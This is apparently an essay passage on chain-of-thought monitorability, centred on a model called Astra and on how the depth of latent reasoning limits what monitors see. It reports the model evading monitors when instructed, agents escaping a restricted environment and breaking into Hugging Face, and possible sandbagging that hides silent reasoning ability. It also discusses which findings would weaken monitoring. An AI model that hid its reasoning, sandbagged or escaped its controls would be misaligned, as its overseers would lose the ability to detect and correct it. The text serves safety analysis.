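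Developers can also improve monitoring by using more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better if they can ask the model follow-up questions and read the chain of thought behind its replies. Inc. Russia's account of OpenAI's research adds that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. If companies accepted the extra computation, they could use models that have to write out more of their reasoning because they can do less of it silently.

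According to the same account, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. So the large increase in Astra's control does not by itself show that monitoring fails. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but it thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that do not require a chain of thought.

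### Monitoring as one layer

OpenAI's own tests without such instructions also show a decline. In these tests, a monitor answers questions about what a model did, such as whether a hint influenced the model's answer. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, the difference mostly disappeared, though it remained in a few tests. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to write out its reasoning.

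These results are consistent with the narrower argument that monitors can catch a model that needs to write out its reasoning. They weaken the claim that a dangerous model will need to, because Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without writing than earlier models could.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that monitorability has decreased. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its system card that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

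Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that combines probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and agents that investigate full transcripts. Probes could in principle detect latent reasoning that a reader of the text would miss. When OpenAI replayed the records of an incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging for monitoring as a whole, but an attack this long leaves many visible actions, so it doesn't test whether chains of thought reveal short, silent plans.

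### Findings on depth that should change trust

| Finding | Effect on trust in monitoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail at the same low depth in every domain, even after training on all intermediate results | higher | better training is unlikely to remove the need to write |
| The limit appears only after training on final answers at a single depth | little or none | companies may train in ways that avoid it |
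| The limit is low for graphs but much higher for code or other skills that attacks require | lower | results on graphs would not carry over to harmful plans |
| Rewarding short chains of thought increases the number of latent steps | lower | ordinary cost savings would reduce what monitors can see |
| Adding loops increases the number of latent steps in several domains | lower for looped models | they could do more between readable tokens |
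| Models can pass results through unrelated text | much lower | having to write would no longer make a plan visible |

A gradual decline in accuracy with depth would give less protection than a hard limit on depth. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a model completes 40 steps about 1.5% of the time. That could easily look like complete failure in a single test, but the model would succeed about 15 times in 1,000 attempts. The danger depends on whether failed attempts are noticeable, since a monitor that catches most of them might stop the model long before it succeeds.

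A test in which a model fails at eight steps shows only that this model failed with that prompt and training. To make a safety case, the developer needs evidence that the model couldn't succeed under better conditions. A model that can sandbag might also hide its silent reasoning ability. Redwood Research therefore recommends measuring this ability after substantial training on similar tasks, and having outside experts check the results.

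It also suggests comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. Suppose that in past models, overall ability rose by two points for every point of ability without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raised both by two points, its gain without a chain of thought would be twice what the trend predicts. A company could use this comparison to learn early that an architecture is unusually bad for monitoring. But even a model that follows the trend could eventually work out a dangerous plan without a chain of thought, so the company would also need to know how much silent reasoning such a plan takes.
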